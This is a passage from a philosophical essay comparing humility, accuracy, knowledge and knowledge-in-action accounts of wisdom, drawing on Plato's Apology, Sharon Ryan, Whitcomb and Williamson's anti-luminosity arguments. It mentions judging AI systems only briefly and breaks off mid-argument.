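# Four accounts of wisdom (humility, accuracy, knowledge, and knowledge put into action) and their use in judging artificial agents

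## What the question is and how the four accounts arose

Wisdom is the quality people hope to find in someone whose judgement they would trust on the most important matters. Philosophy is named after it, since the Greek *philosophia* means love of wisdom. According to Nicholas Smith's encyclopedia article *Wisdom* (1998), ancient writers thought of wisdom as the knowledge a person needs to discern the good and live the good life. Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), list Boethius, Avicenna and Maimonides among the later thinkers who held it to be the highest good of the intellect. Smith found that the subject had almost disappeared from the philosophy of his own day. Dennis Whitcomb complained in his handbook chapter *Wisdom* (2011) that epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) had inherited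 a large set of connected questions from the ancients but had arbitrarily neglected the question of wisdom.

Philosophers have given four main accounts of what a person must be like to count as wise. The word "epistemic", which appears in two of them, means "to do with knowledge".

1. Epistemic humility: a wise person recognises her own ignorance or the limits of her intellect.
2. Epistemic accuracy: a wise person is right both about what she knows and about what she does not know.
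3. Knowledge: a wise person has knowledge of the right kind, which some philosophers take to be extensive knowledge of important subjects such as science, history and philosophy (the factual-knowledge account) and others take to be knowledge of how to live well (the living-well account).
4. Knowledge put into action: a wise person knows how to live well and also does live well, a further requirement that goes by the name of the success condition.

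The choice between the four accounts matters to anyone who has to compare the judgment of different people or AI systems, such as a person looking for an adviser, a psychologist writing a test of wisdom, or an engineer assessing an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. They have to decide which qualities to look for, because someone can have some of them without the others. For example, a person who knows a great deal may still overrate that knowledge, and it is possible to be scrupulous about one's own ignorance without having any useful knowledge to offer.

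### The oracle at Delphi

Much of the modern discussion goes back to a few pages of Plato's *Apology*, his version of the speech Socrates made in his own defence at his trial in Athens. In this passage (20e–23c), Socrates explains how he came to have both a reputation for wisdom and so many enemies. Harold North Fowler translated the *Apology* for *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 1* (1914).

Socrates' friend Chaerephon once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess replied that no one was. This puzzled Socrates when he heard about it. He was not aware of being wise at all, yet he believed that the god who spoke through the priestess could not lie. So he set out to find someone wiser than himself, whom he could present to the oracle as a counterexample.

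Socrates began by questioning a politician who seemed wise to many people, and most of all to himself, but turned out not to be. Socrates concluded that neither of them knew anything "fine and good", but that he had a small advantage because, unlike the politician, he did not think he did. He then turned to the poets. Almost any bystander could explain their poems better than they could, so he concluded that they wrote by natural gift and inspiration. Yet because of their poetry, they thought they were the wisest of people in other things too.

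Socrates questioned the craftsmen last. They did know many fine things that he did not, and he says they were wiser than he was in this way. Their fault was to suppose that skill in a craft also made them wise about "the other most important matters". Socrates asked himself whether he would rather have both their wisdom and their folly or neither, and he chose neither. He concluded that only the god is really wise, that human wisdom is worth little or nothing, and that the oracle had used him as an example. The wisest human being is whoever recognises, as Socrates does, that his wisdom is worthless.

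Socrates puts the lesson differently at different points, so readers can draw more than one account from it. His closing words, about recognising that one is of no account, point to epistemic humility. His remark after the first politician, that he does not think he knows what he does not know, is closer to epistemic accuracy, since it concerns the match between what a person thinks he knows and what he knows. Socrates' own case fits both readings, because a man who knows practically nothing, and thinks that he knows practically nothing, is both humble and accurate. The craftsmen help to separate the two. A shoemaker who claimed to know about shoes and nothing else would be accurate, but he would still be claiming knowledge. Sharon Ryan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom*, suggests that Socrates might have counted such a craftsman as wise.

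The passage also gives some support to the knowledge account. Socrates grants that knowing fine things made the craftsmen wiser in one way, and his complaint that they were ignorant of the most important matters implies that some subjects bear on wisdom more than others. The passage gives very little support to the fourth account. Socrates does act on what he has learned, to the point of neglecting his own affairs and living in poverty, but he does not say that acting on it is part of wisdom. That idea owes much more to Aristotle, who held that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

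### Where the fourfold division comes from

The positions are old, but the division into four is recent. Sharon Ryan used it to organise the first version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom*, which was online by January 2007, and the entry still had the same four headings in 2012. She criticised each account and combined what she thought survived into a new definition, on which a wise person has extensive factual and theoretical knowledge, knows how to live well, succeeds at living well, and has very few unjustified beliefs.

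A blog post called *Wisdoms* (2007) objected to the scheme that same January. Its writer thought Ryan had left out what was perhaps the dominant view over the centuries, that wisdom is a disposition to judge rightly about the first and most important things. On that view, a person can be wise within a particular field. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas allowed that someone may be wise in medicine or architecture if he knows the highest causes in that field and can judge and order everything else in it by them. Such a person may have no idea how to live. The objection seems partly right. The living-well account covers good judgement about how to live, but none of the four accounts covers wisdom within a single field, and later philosophers have had to make room for it. Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan report that Stephen Grimm, for example, separates being wise as a person from being wise as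 a mechanic or a botanist.

By 2013, the year given on *Notes to Wisdom*, Ryan had rewritten *Wisdom*, her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She moved knowledge put into action into the section on knowledge, renamed her own combined definition "the hybrid theory" and argued against it, and ended with a new proposal that wisdom is a deep and comprehensive kind of rationality.

The July 2026 entry, which she wrote with Shane Ryan, drops the old headings. It has parts on wisdom and virtue, the domain of wisdom (what the wise person understands), and whether the wise person lives well. The earlier positions are still recognisable, with humility discussed under virtue, knowledge under domain, and the success condition under living well. Accuracy is now only a supporting requirement that a wise person nearly always believes, or suspends belief, as they should. Whitcomb divides the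 field differently. He groups humility and accuracy as "apologetic" views, after the *Apology*, and distinguishes these from practical views and "twofold" views, which recognise two kinds of wisdom.

Wisdom doesn't have to be divided into four accounts, but the older division is useful for assessing somebody's judgement because each account gives the reader something different to look for: an admission of ignorance, a match between claimed and actual knowledge, a body of knowledge, or conduct.

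### Definitions, counterexamples and some distinctions

Most of the argument consists of proposed definitions and attempts to refute them. A typical definition has the form "S is wise if and only if …", where S is any person and the rest states one or more conditions. (Philosophers shorten "if and only if" to "iff".) A condition is necessary if nobody can be wise without meeting it, and sufficient if everybody who meets it is wise. For example, being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor but not sufficient, because a widow is also unmarried.

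A single clear case can refute such a definition. A wise person who fails the condition shows that it is not necessary, and an unwise person who meets it shows that it is not sufficient. Socrates tested the priestess's statement in the same way. She had said that no one was wiser than he was, so he needed to find only one wiser person to refute it.

A defender of a definition can answer a counterexample by disputing the verdict on the case, by arguing that the case could not happen as described, or by accepting the counterexample and adding a condition. The success condition is one such addition, meant to rule out people who know all about living well but behave recklessly. These arguments depend on judgements that thoughtful readers do not always share, particularly when the case involves a devil or a being with godlike knowledge, so a counterexample is probably about as strong as the agreement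 on it. If a definition treats wisdom as a matter of degree rather than as all-or-nothing, the most informative cases often compare two people who differ in one respect, and the reader judges which is wiser.

One recurring distinction is between knowledge and justified belief. A justified belief is held on good grounds but may still be false, whereas nobody can know something false. Suppose a traveller reads in the official timetable that her train leaves at nine, but the railway moved it to half past eight an hour ago. Her belief is justified, but she does not know when the train leaves. A definition that requires knowledge therefore makes wisdom depend partly on luck, and this worry later led Ryan to drop the requirement.

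Knowing that something is true also seems to differ from knowing how to do something. A person may know many facts about swimming and still be unable to swim. The factual-knowledge account is about knowing-that, while the living-well account is about knowing how. Philosophers dispute whether these are really two kinds of knowledge. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson have argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing-that. Whitcomb leaves the question open, and it can mostly stay open in the debate about wisdom.

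Aristotle's distinction between theoretical and practical wisdom is the oldest of these. Theoretical wisdom (*sophia*) is deep understanding of fundamental truths. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is good judgement about what to do and how to live, considering life as a whole and not just a part of it such as health or strength. In passages that Ryan quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle says that Thales and Anaxagoras had theoretical wisdom but lacked practical wisdom, because they knew remarkable and difficult things but not what was to their own advantage. Aristotle called both states wisdom, but many later philosophers would call Thales very learned rather than wise. Much of the disagreement between the factual-knowledge account and the living-well account is about whether learning like his is enough for wisdom.

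### Whitcomb's six tests

Whitcomb proposes six tests of what a good theory of wisdom would achieve, which give a common standard for comparing the four accounts. Counterexamples are of little help in setting such a standard, though they can show that a theory is wrong.

A theory of wisdom should explain why wise people tend to give good advice, like the sage of popular imagination whom people visit when they do not know what to do. It should also explain why wise people tend not to be wicked. Whitcomb thinks a person can be both wise and wicked, and his example is Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells his soul. He can think of hardly any others, so he thinks a theory needs to explain why such people are rare. Aristotle would have said that there are none.

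A theory should also explain why foolishness is in some sense the absence of wisdom. The phrase "in some sense" leaves room for people who are wise about one thing and foolish about another, which *Wisdoms* considers perfectly possible. The theory should explain, too, why wisdom is hard to get. Most people do not seem especially wise, and Whitcomb cites psychological research that found high degrees of wisdom to be rare. This requirement is awkward for any account whose condition is easy to meet, such as believing that one is not wise.

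A good theory should also identify what each writer on wisdom got right, since Whitcomb reasons that these writers are intelligent and well informed, and so unlikely to be completely wrong. He finds something right in the readings of the *Apology* by pointing out that people who misjudge what they know make bad decisions, so anyone who knows how to live well will tend to be humble and accurate. Finally, a theory should fit particular cases, explaining why each person is or is not wise.

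Whitcomb drew up this list while arguing for his own theory, on which practical wisdom is knowing how to live well and theoretical wisdom is deep understanding. He finds that his theory passes all six tests. One can use the tests without accepting that result, but they slightly favor any theory that includes knowledge of how to live, because the tests of advice, wickedness and foolishness all concern the conduct of life. The test of particular cases has the same problem as counterexamples, since people must agree on who is wise before they can use it to judge a theory. Difficulty is perhaps the most neutral of the six.

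### From a concept to a measurement

Even with a definition of wisdom that passed every test, we would still need a way to find out who is wise. Operationalising a concept means turning it into something an investigator can measure, usually a task, a questionnaire or a record of behaviour, with a rule for scoring it. Epistemic accuracy is fairly easy to operationalise. An investigator could ask someone a hundred questions, have her say each time whether she knows the answer, and count how often she is right about that. Construct validity is the degree to which such a test measures the concept it is meant to measure, which psychologists call the "construct". A test can fall short because it leaves something out. A hundred trivia questions, for example, would not show whether she knows anything important. A test can also pick up something else, as when people who fill in a questionnaire about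 admitting their mistakes describe the person they would like to be. Consistent scores do not establish validity, because a test can be wrong in the same way every time.

The philosopher Jason Swartwood doubts that the existing tests of wisdom have this validity. According to Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan's summary in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that psychologists are measuring something different from practical wisdom as philosophers understand it. He also regards wisdom as a normative ideal, a standard for how people ought to judge and live, so he thinks empirical research alone cannot give an adequate account of it. Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, therefore calls for using both philosophy and empirical science. If he is right, nobody can judge the validity of a wisdom test without first saying which account of wisdom the test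 is for. For example, a questionnaire that counts admissions of ignorance might measure epistemic humility well but be a very poor test of whether someone knows how to live well.

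## Wisdom as epistemic humility

Philosophers have stated the humility account of wisdom in at least four ways.

1. The not-wise version: S is wise if and only if S believes that S is not wise.
2. The know-nothing version: S is wise if and only if S believes that S does not know anything.
3. The great-questions version: S is wise to the extent that S does not believe that she knows the answers to the most important and perplexing questions of philosophy.
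4. The known-gaps version: S is wise to the extent that S knows what she fails to know.

Sharon Ryan set out the not-wise and know-nothing versions in her original entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The great-questions version comes from the encyclopedia's 2026 entry, and the known-gaps version from Whitcomb's handbook chapter. These writers all reject the versions they state, so it is worth looking for one that supporters of the humility account would defend.

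A person who has never thought about justice or virtue does not believe that she knows what they are, so she meets the great-questions condition without having recognised anything about herself. The known-gaps version requires knowledge, so mistaken modesty does not count, such as when a person thinks she can't do long division but can. The know-nothing version bases wisdom on a belief that nobody could know to be true, since anyone who knew that she knew nothing would know something. That belief is also nearly always false, because almost everybody knows at least her own name.

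### Why the not-wise version is unstable

Suppose Anna accepts the not-wise version and also believes that she is not wise. No problem arises unless she considers the two together. Once she notices that she believes she is not wise, she can infer from the definition that she is wise, which gives her a reason to drop the belief. If she drops it, she no longer meets the condition, whether she now thinks she is wise or has no opinion. When she notices this, she can infer that she is not wise, and the same reasoning starts again. She can stop only by holding contradictory beliefs, giving up the definition, or not thinking about it.

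The definition also strangely implies that everyone with a consistent opinion about her own wisdom is wrong. If Anna believes that she is not wise, then by the definition she is wise, so her belief is false. If she believes only that she is wise, she doesn't meet the definition, so she is not wise and her belief is again false.

This doesn't strictly prove the not-wise version false, because a definition of wisdom could perhaps be true even if no wise person could accept it and reflect on it for long. To refute it, we must also assume that a wise person could understand what wisdom is and examine herself in light of it. That seems hard to deny in a theory drawn from Socrates, who spent much of his life examining himself and others. Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan add in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, in practice, people who give advice probably need some confidence that they are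 wise, at least compared with those around them.

Humility itself raises a milder puzzle. Saying "I am humble" sounds self-defeating, although nobody minds a kind person saying that she is kind. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, note that this depends on context. A job applicant may reasonably say that she is humble if the advertisement asks for someone with an accurate sense of her own weaknesses. When the remark does sound odd, they suggest, it is because the speaker is claiming a strength that consists in owning up to weaknesses. A humble person can therefore consistently believe that she is humble, but a person who is wise by the not-wise version can't consistently believe that she is wise.

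### What Socrates denied knowing

People often quote Socrates as saying "I know that I know nothing", but he does not say this in the *Apology*, and it is not his view. J. H. Lesher (1987), in *Socrates' Disavowal of Knowledge*, counts nine places in that speech alone where Socrates claims knowledge. Some concern everyday matters, such as his claim to know that young people will listen to him wherever he goes. Others concern morality, and the best known is his claim to know that it is evil and base to do injustice and to disobey a superior, whether god or man. When Socrates denies having knowledge, he nearly always means knowledge of the topic at hand. Lesher finds only two passages that might be more general, and in one of them Socrates says only that he knew "hardly anything".

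It is less clear whether Socrates believed he was not wise. Sharon Ryan argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that he must have believed the oracle, and so believed on some level that he was wise, because otherwise he would have had no puzzle to solve. But Lesher shows that Socrates denies having any of the kinds of wisdom that Athenians recognised, including the natural science of the Ionian philosophers and the expertise of the sophists, who taught for a living.

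Both observations can be right if Socrates has two kinds of wisdom in mind. According to Swartwood and Tiberius in *Philosophical Foundations of Wisdom*, he credits himself with "human wisdom", an awareness that he is ignorant of the most important things, but lacks a deep understanding of what is good and virtuous. This suggests a revised definition, on which a person has human wisdom if and only if she believes that she lacks the greater kind. Anna can accept this definition and keep reflecting on it, because concluding that she has human wisdom gives her no reason to think she has the greater kind. But the definition doesn't explain what the greater kind is, which is presumably what most people want to know.

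Socrates' claims to knowledge still have to be reconciled with his denials that he has it. One proposal is that he only pretended to be ignorant to draw people out, and another is that he gave up on knowledge and settled for true belief. Gregory Vlastos rejected both in a 1985 article that Lesher discusses at length. Pretence would break Socrates' own rule that people in a discussion must say what they believe, and it would not explain his denials in a courtroom speech, where there is nobody to draw out. If he had settled for true belief, his lifelong search for knowledge would have been a charade.

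Vlastos thought that Socrates used the word "know" in two senses. In the strong sense, a person knows only what is certain, and Socrates denied knowing anything in this sense. In the weaker sense, a person knows what has stood up to the elenchus, Socrates' method of testing a belief by cross-examination. Socrates could claim a fair amount of this weaker knowledge.

Lesher objects that Socrates elsewhere insists that a word picks out a single quality, so it would be out of character for him to use "know" in two senses. An unreliable method also doesn't force anyone to redefine its result. A driver who distrusts mechanics can say that he thinks his car is repaired but isn't sure, without giving "repaired" a new sense. Socrates also speaks of his moral knowledge as secure and doesn't suggest that the next argument might overturn it.

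Lesher's own solution is that Socrates denies knowing general truths about virtue, such as what it is or whether it guarantees happiness, but claims to know that particular actions are right or wrong. Some scholars reply that, for Socrates, nobody can tell whether an action is just without knowing what justice is. Lesher answers that the texts show only that this knowledge is enough to judge the action, not that it is required. I find the distinction helpful, but it fits Socrates' most famous claim rather awkwardly, because "doing injustice is evil" sounds more like a general truth than a verdict on a particular action.

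Gail Fine's *Does Socrates Claim to Know that He Knows Nothing?* (2008) addresses the same apparent contradiction. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her collected papers, *Essays in Ancient Epistemology*, her answer depends on the several Greek words Socrates uses for knowing and being aware. On her reading, he is most likely saying that he is aware of lacking some high form of knowledge, which is not a contradiction.

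The great-questions version probably comes closest of the four to this Socrates, who is confident about many things but not about what virtue is. It isn't quite his view, though, because on Lesher's reading his wisdom consists only in not thinking that he knows things he does not know. Someone who had discovered what virtue is, and believed that she had, would not be making the politician's mistake, but under the great-questions version, her discovery would count against her being wise.

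### Owning one's limitations

Recent philosophers have developed much richer accounts of intellectual humility, and these offer the best hope for the humility account of wisdom. Allan Hazlett proposes that humility is a disposition to form proper beliefs about how well founded one's beliefs are. Whitcomb and colleagues object that someone can have the proper belief without being humble. Their example is a man who rightly thinks that his opinions on current affairs are unjustified, yet keeps making proclamations about politics and turns hostile when anyone questions him. They also reject the idea that humble people underestimate themselves, because a person can see her strengths accurately and still deal well with her weaknesses.

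Their own view is that intellectual humility means being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and owning them. These limitations include gaps in knowledge, a bad memory, poor arithmetic and a habit of jumping to conclusions. A properly attentive person thinks of a limitation when it matters, but not all the time. Owning a limitation involves believing that one has it, recognizing the trouble it causes, admitting it to others when appropriate, caring about it, and regretting it without hostility.

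A person can fall short in any of these respects. Someone may be aware of a limitation without owning it, like an associate dean who knows that he is terrible at budgets but blames his staff when he overspends, or a student who cheerfully admits that he can't write an essay and doesn't care.

This makes humility a mean between two faults. An arrogant person attends too little to his limitations, while a servile person attends to little else. The right attitude to one's strengths is a separate trait, which the four philosophers call proper pride. A talented woman whose family belittled her as a child may therefore lack proper pride and underrate her talents, but still be humble.

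One difficulty with keeping the traits apart is that a man who owned all his limitations but boasted endlessly about his intelligence would count as both humble and arrogant. Whitcomb and colleagues accept that this can happen, but only in someone whose attitudes are inconsistent. A woman whose memory is worse than that of 5 per cent of people also has a better memory than about 95 per cent, and she could not consistently own one fact and have the wrong attitude to the other. This reply works for memory, where the strength and the limitation lie on the same scale, but it is less convincing for a man who speaks no Portuguese, because it is hard to see what strength corresponds to that limitation. Other critics object that the account leaves out how humble people treat those they talk to. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, replies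 that some of this good treatment expresses other virtues and that the rest is already part of owning one's limitations.

Although *Intellectual Humility* is not about wisdom, it suggests a fifth version of the humility account, on which a person is wise to the extent that she attends properly to her intellectual limitations and owns them. This owning version is stable, because a person can own her limitations and still believe she is wise. It also explains why wisdom is hard to get, since owning a limitation takes much more than saying "I don't know". And it helps explain why wise people give good advice. Whitcomb and colleagues expect humble people to defer to those who are better placed, seek help, and revise cherished beliefs when they learn of evidence against them. They call these predictions plausible rather than established.

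Texts from outside the Greek tradition also support the humility account. Shane Ryan and Sharon Ryan, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cite the Confucian *Analects* (2.17) and the Daoist *Daodejing* (chapter 71) as connecting wisdom with knowing one's own ignorance. They also report a reading of the *Zhuangzi*, another Daoist classic, on which intellectual humility helps a person engage openly with the world. Agreement among such different traditions is some evidence for the humility account. The *Daodejing* passage is closer to a pure humility account than the *Analects* passage, since it praises knowing that one does not know. In the *Analects* passage, Confucius tells a pupil to recognise both what he knows and what he doesn't, which is nearer to epistemic accuracy.

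### Three test cases

A gambler who has lost his savings three times may correctly believe that he is not wise. The not-wise version implies that he is wise, which is absurd. Many people who think themselves unwise are right, so believing oneself unwise cannot be sufficient for wisdom. It does not seem to be necessary either, because someone might be wise enough to realise that she is wise.

The owning version handles the gambler much better. If he only announces that he is a fool and goes on betting, he does not own the limitation. Swartwood and Tiberius describe a similar character, Jones, who is aware of his ignorance of the most important things but doesn't care about improving himself or understanding them. They say his awareness hardly merits calling him wise. The owning version has the same implication, because Jones doesn't care about his limitations. If the gambler regrets his habit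 and asks his sister to look after his money, he is at least wiser than another gambler who blames the cards, which counts in favour of humility.

A beginner who admits her ignorance is a bigger problem for the humility account. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, she has just started to study the big questions of philosophy and admits that she does not know any of the answers. On the great-questions version, this makes her as wise as Socrates was at the end of his life. The owning version does not help, because she can also be attentive to her ignorance, regret it, and work hard to reduce it. She is an admirable student, but few people would ask her for advice about a family crisis.

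A defender of the humility account could say that Socrates' ignorance differs from a beginner's because he spent years testing answers and finding out why they failed, while the beginner has only just heard the questions. I think that is true, but the defender has then conceded that Socrates is wiser because he knows much more about which answers fail and why, not because he is humbler.

Whitcomb's counterexample to the known-gaps version is a being with godlike knowledge. Such a being has very little ignorance to know about, so it would not count as humble in this sense, yet it might well be wise. The strength of the counterexample depends on what "to the extent that" means. If it refers to the number of gaps a person knows about, the being scores close to zero, and anyone who fills a known gap becomes a little less wise. If it refers to the proportion of her gaps that a person knows about,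 a being with a single gap could get a full score by knowing about it, and only a being with no gaps would have no score.

Defenders of humility have two other replies. They can restrict the account to human beings, as Socrates perhaps does when he says that only the god is really wise. But then wisdom would be one thing in a god and something quite different in a person, and the account would not explain why we use the same word for both. Or they can treat humility as a disposition, so that the godlike being is humble if it would acknowledge any limitations it turned out to have. The being could then be wise, but for the wrong reason, since its enormous knowledge would play no part in making it so.

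### Humility as part of wisdom or a sign of it

The example of the beginner shows that humility is not enough for wisdom. Humility may still be a necessary component of wisdom, or it may only tend to accompany it. In *Intellectual Humility in Interdisciplinary Projects*, Battaly, Whitcomb and colleagues (2019) draw the general distinction between what a thing is and what it is correlated with. In Plato's view, for example, true belief goes along with knowledge but is not the same thing.

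I lean towards thinking that humility is a component of wisdom in human beings. Everyone has intellectual limitations, and a person who ignored hers would go wrong where they mattered. It would be strange to call her wise, even if her judgement was sound elsewhere. The godlike being makes it doubtful that every possible wise creature must be humble, but we are unlikely to have to assess such a being. Psychologists often treat humility as a component of wisdom too. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, wisdom researchers count recognising the limits of one's knowledge as a core part of wise thinking.

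If an adviser never admits to a mistake or a gap in her knowledge, that is strong evidence against her wisdom. Humility is only weak evidence of wisdom, because many unwise people also admit to their mistakes and ignorance. Humility may also help people to become wise. Swartwood and Tiberius argue that Socrates valued awareness of one's own ignorance because it spurs people to seek a deep understanding of what is good.

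These points limit what we could learn from a measure of humility. Suppose an investigator asks three people a hundred questions on topics people often need advice about. Ada knows 90 of the answers, gives them, and says "I don't know" to the other 10. Ben knows only 10 and says "I don't know" to the other 90. Cleo knows 60 but says "I don't know" every time.

| | Answers known | Times she or he says "I don't know" | Times this is true | Share of unknown answers admitted |
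|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Ben | 10 | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Cleo | 60 | 100 | 40 | 100% |

Cleo ranks first if the investigator counts all admissions of ignorance, and Ben ranks first if only true admissions count. All three tie on the share of their ignorance that they admit. Most people would want to consult Ada, but she never ranks first on her own, because a pure measure of humility gives credit for recognised ignorance and none for recognised knowledge.

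The owning version would at least allow the investigator to criticise Cleo if she exaggerated her limitations, since that is servile rather than humble. *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility* (Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues, 2018) presents a questionnaire built around that contrast. But to find out whether Cleo is exaggerating, the investigator has to compare what she says she knows with what she does know, which means checking her knowledge as well as her ignorance.

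## Wisdom as epistemic accuracy

Cleo knows 60 of the 100 answers but says "I don't know" every time. She never claims knowledge she lacks, yet she is wrong 60 times about what she knows. On the accuracy account of wisdom, these mistakes count against her. The account has three versions.

1. The exact version: S is wise if and only if, for every proposition p, S believes that she knows p if and only if she does know p.
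2. The justified version: S is wise if and only if, for every proposition p, S believes that she knows p if and only if her belief in p is highly justified.
3. The degree version: S is wise to the extent that she knows the facts about what she knows and the facts about what she does not know.

Ryan states the exact and justified versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and the degree version comes from Whitcomb. To write the first two in symbols, let W mean that S is wise, Kp that S knows p, Jp that S's belief in p is highly justified, and BKp that S believes that she knows p. ∀p means "for every proposition p", and ↔ means "if and only if".

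- Exact version: W ↔ ∀p (BKp ↔ Kp)
- Justified version: W ↔ ∀p (BKp ↔ Jp)

The brackets in the exact version contain two conditions. Whenever S believes that she knows something, she must know it (no overclaiming), and whenever she knows something, she must believe that she knows it (no disowning). The politician Socrates questioned was overclaiming, while Cleo is disowning, which most versions of the humility account do not treat as a fault.

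Suppose that a fourth person, Dan, also knows 60 of the answers but claims to know all 100, and that all four people say what they believe.

| | Answers known | Answers she or he claims to know | Times right about whether she or he knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 90 | 90 | 100 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Cleo | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Dan | 60 | 100 | 60 |

Cleo came first when the investigator counted admissions of ignorance, and now she comes last. Ben, who knows almost nothing, still ties with Ada.

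The exact version has some advantages over the humility account. It fits Socrates fairly well, and a person can accept it and believe she is wise without contradicting herself. It also helps explain why people would want a wise adviser. If an adviser is accurate about her own knowledge, her clients can tell when to rely on her and when to go elsewhere.

But the exact version requires little of S where she is ignorant. If she does not know p, she only has to lack the belief that she knows it, so someone who has never heard of quantum mechanics meets the requirement for that subject without noticing any gap in her knowledge. The degree version is stricter here because it requires S to know that the gap exists.

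### Wise people who were wrong about what they knew

The no-overclaiming condition covers every proposition, so a single mistake disqualifies a person. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, mentions the philosophers and scientists who were once certain they knew that space obeyed Euclidean geometry, the kind taught in school. They were wrong, so they did not know it. Williamson concludes only that humans can make mistakes in telling knowledge from ignorance. The exact version of the accuracy account also implies that none of those people was wise.

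Ryan thinks that every plausible example of a wise person, including Socrates, Maimonides, King Solomon, Einstein, Goethe and Gandhi, has made some mistake of this kind. If she is right, the exact version implies that nobody has ever been wise.

A person could try to avoid overestimating what she knows by claiming to know only what is completely certain. But then she would deny knowing many things she does know, such as where she parked her car this morning. Anyone who cannot always tell what she knows from what she doesn't has to accept more of one kind of error to make fewer of the other.

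The geometers had excellent grounds for their belief about space and were unlucky that it was false, so under the justified version, believing that they knew it does not count against them. This version also suits Socrates' method, which was to ask people for their reasons. But a belief may be justified even if the person who holds it cannot give reasons. A shoemaker may be able to tell sound leather by touch without being able to explain how. Many philosophers would say that his belief is justified because his touch is reliable, even if he could not defend it to Socrates. Ryan points out that the *Apology* gives almost no detail of the conversations, so readers cannot tell whether Socrates found unjustified beliefs or only beliefs that people could not defend.

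Replacing knowledge with justification also causes a new problem. Suppose Anna holds one ticket in a fair lottery with a million tickets. Her belief that it will lose is extremely well supported, yet most philosophers would deny that she knows it will lose, and Anna may sensibly agree. The justified version then implies that she is not wise, because she does not believe that her highly justified belief is knowledge. A defender could reply that odds alone never highly justify an outright belief. That may be right, but the definition would then depend on a difficult theory of justification that has little to do with wisdom.

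### Knowing without being able to tell that one knows

The no-disowning condition looks easier to meet, at least for people less timid than Cleo. Nobody forms a further belief, for each thing she knows, that she knows it. A wise woman may never have asked herself whether she knows that 17 is less than 4,000,006. The condition should therefore say that she would believe she knew it if she considered the matter.

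Even then, a person may sometimes know something and have no way to find out that she knows it. The shoemaker is one example if he has never had a chance to check his judgements of leather. According to reliabilism, a theory on which knowledge is roughly true belief from a reliable process, he knows the leather is sound. But he has no idea whether his touch is reliable, so he may be unable to tell that he knows. The claim that this never happens is called the KK principle, after the symbols for knowing that one knows. In its more careful form, it says that if someone knows p, she is in a position to know that she knows p. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* explains that reliabilists naturally reject it, while philosophers who think introspection and reflection can reveal whether a belief is well founded naturally accept it.

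In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), Williamson attacked the principle with an argument that does not depend on reliabilism. He calls a condition luminous if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to know that she is. He argues that even feeling cold, which seems as good an example as any, is not luminous.

His argument, set out very clearly in *Are We Luminous?* (Srinivasan, 2013), concerns a woman who wakes at dawn feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so if she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Her feelings change so gradually that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. Four claims about her cannot all be true.

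1. Beginning: at dawn she feels cold.
2. End: at noon she does not feel cold.
3. Luminosity: at every moment, if she feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
4. Margin for error: at every moment before noon, if she knows that she feels cold, she still feels cold one millisecond later.

She feels cold at dawn, so by luminosity she knows at dawn that she feels cold. The margin for error then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. By luminosity she knows this too, so she also feels cold a millisecond after that. If dawn is at six, repeating these two steps for each of the 21.6 million milliseconds until noon implies that she feels cold at noon. This contradicts the second claim, that she does not. Her feeling cold at dawn and not at noon is stipulated, so either luminosity or the margin for error must be false.

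Williamson defends the margin for error by appealing to safety, the idea that someone who knows something could not easily have been wrong about it. Srinivasan illustrates safety with a person who looks out of a window and correctly believes it is raining, unaware that a prankster has put up a screen showing a film of rain. This person does not know it is raining, because they would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped. Similarly, if the woman stops feeling cold a millisecond from now and cannot detect the change, her present belief that she feels cold seems too close to error to be knowledge.

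In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker finds a gap in this defence. Safety rules out false beliefs in similar cases, but it allows the proposition to be false in a similar case if the person does not believe it there. If the woman stopped believing that she felt cold exactly when she stopped feeling cold, she would never have a false belief, and she could know that she felt cold until the feeling ended. This would be no coincidence if feeling cold and believing that one feels cold were partly the same state. Berker argues that Williamson simply assumes they are not.

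Srinivasan replies that a belief has to be true in similar possible cases as well as in the actual one. People tend to go on believing things for a little while, so even if the woman's belief did stop on time, it could easily have lingered. Srinivasan's second argument uses degrees of confidence and is meant to succeed even if feelings and beliefs are linked as Berker suggests.

The accuracy account does not need an answer to the argument about feeling cold, because its problem concerns knowing. Suppose a man learns the date of a treaty at school and slowly forgets it over thirty years. If he knows today that he knows the date, then presumably he still knows the date tomorrow, since he cannot detect a single day's fading. If we also assume that whenever he knows the date he knows that he knows it, then he will still know it after thirty years, which is false. Berker's reply is much less promising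 here. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people can believe that they know something without knowing it, so knowing cannot be the same state as believing that one knows. *Anti-luminosity* similarly concludes that the argument about feeling cold fails but that there is still a counterexample to the luminosity of knowing.

*Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs* (De Rizzo 2025) lays out another of Williamson's arguments against the KK principle in numbered steps. Mr Magoo is looking at a distant tree that is 666 inches tall. He can't judge heights to the inch, so if the tree is n+1 inches tall, he does not know that it isn't n inches tall. He has thought about his eyesight and knows this. He also knows that the tree is not 1 inch tall.

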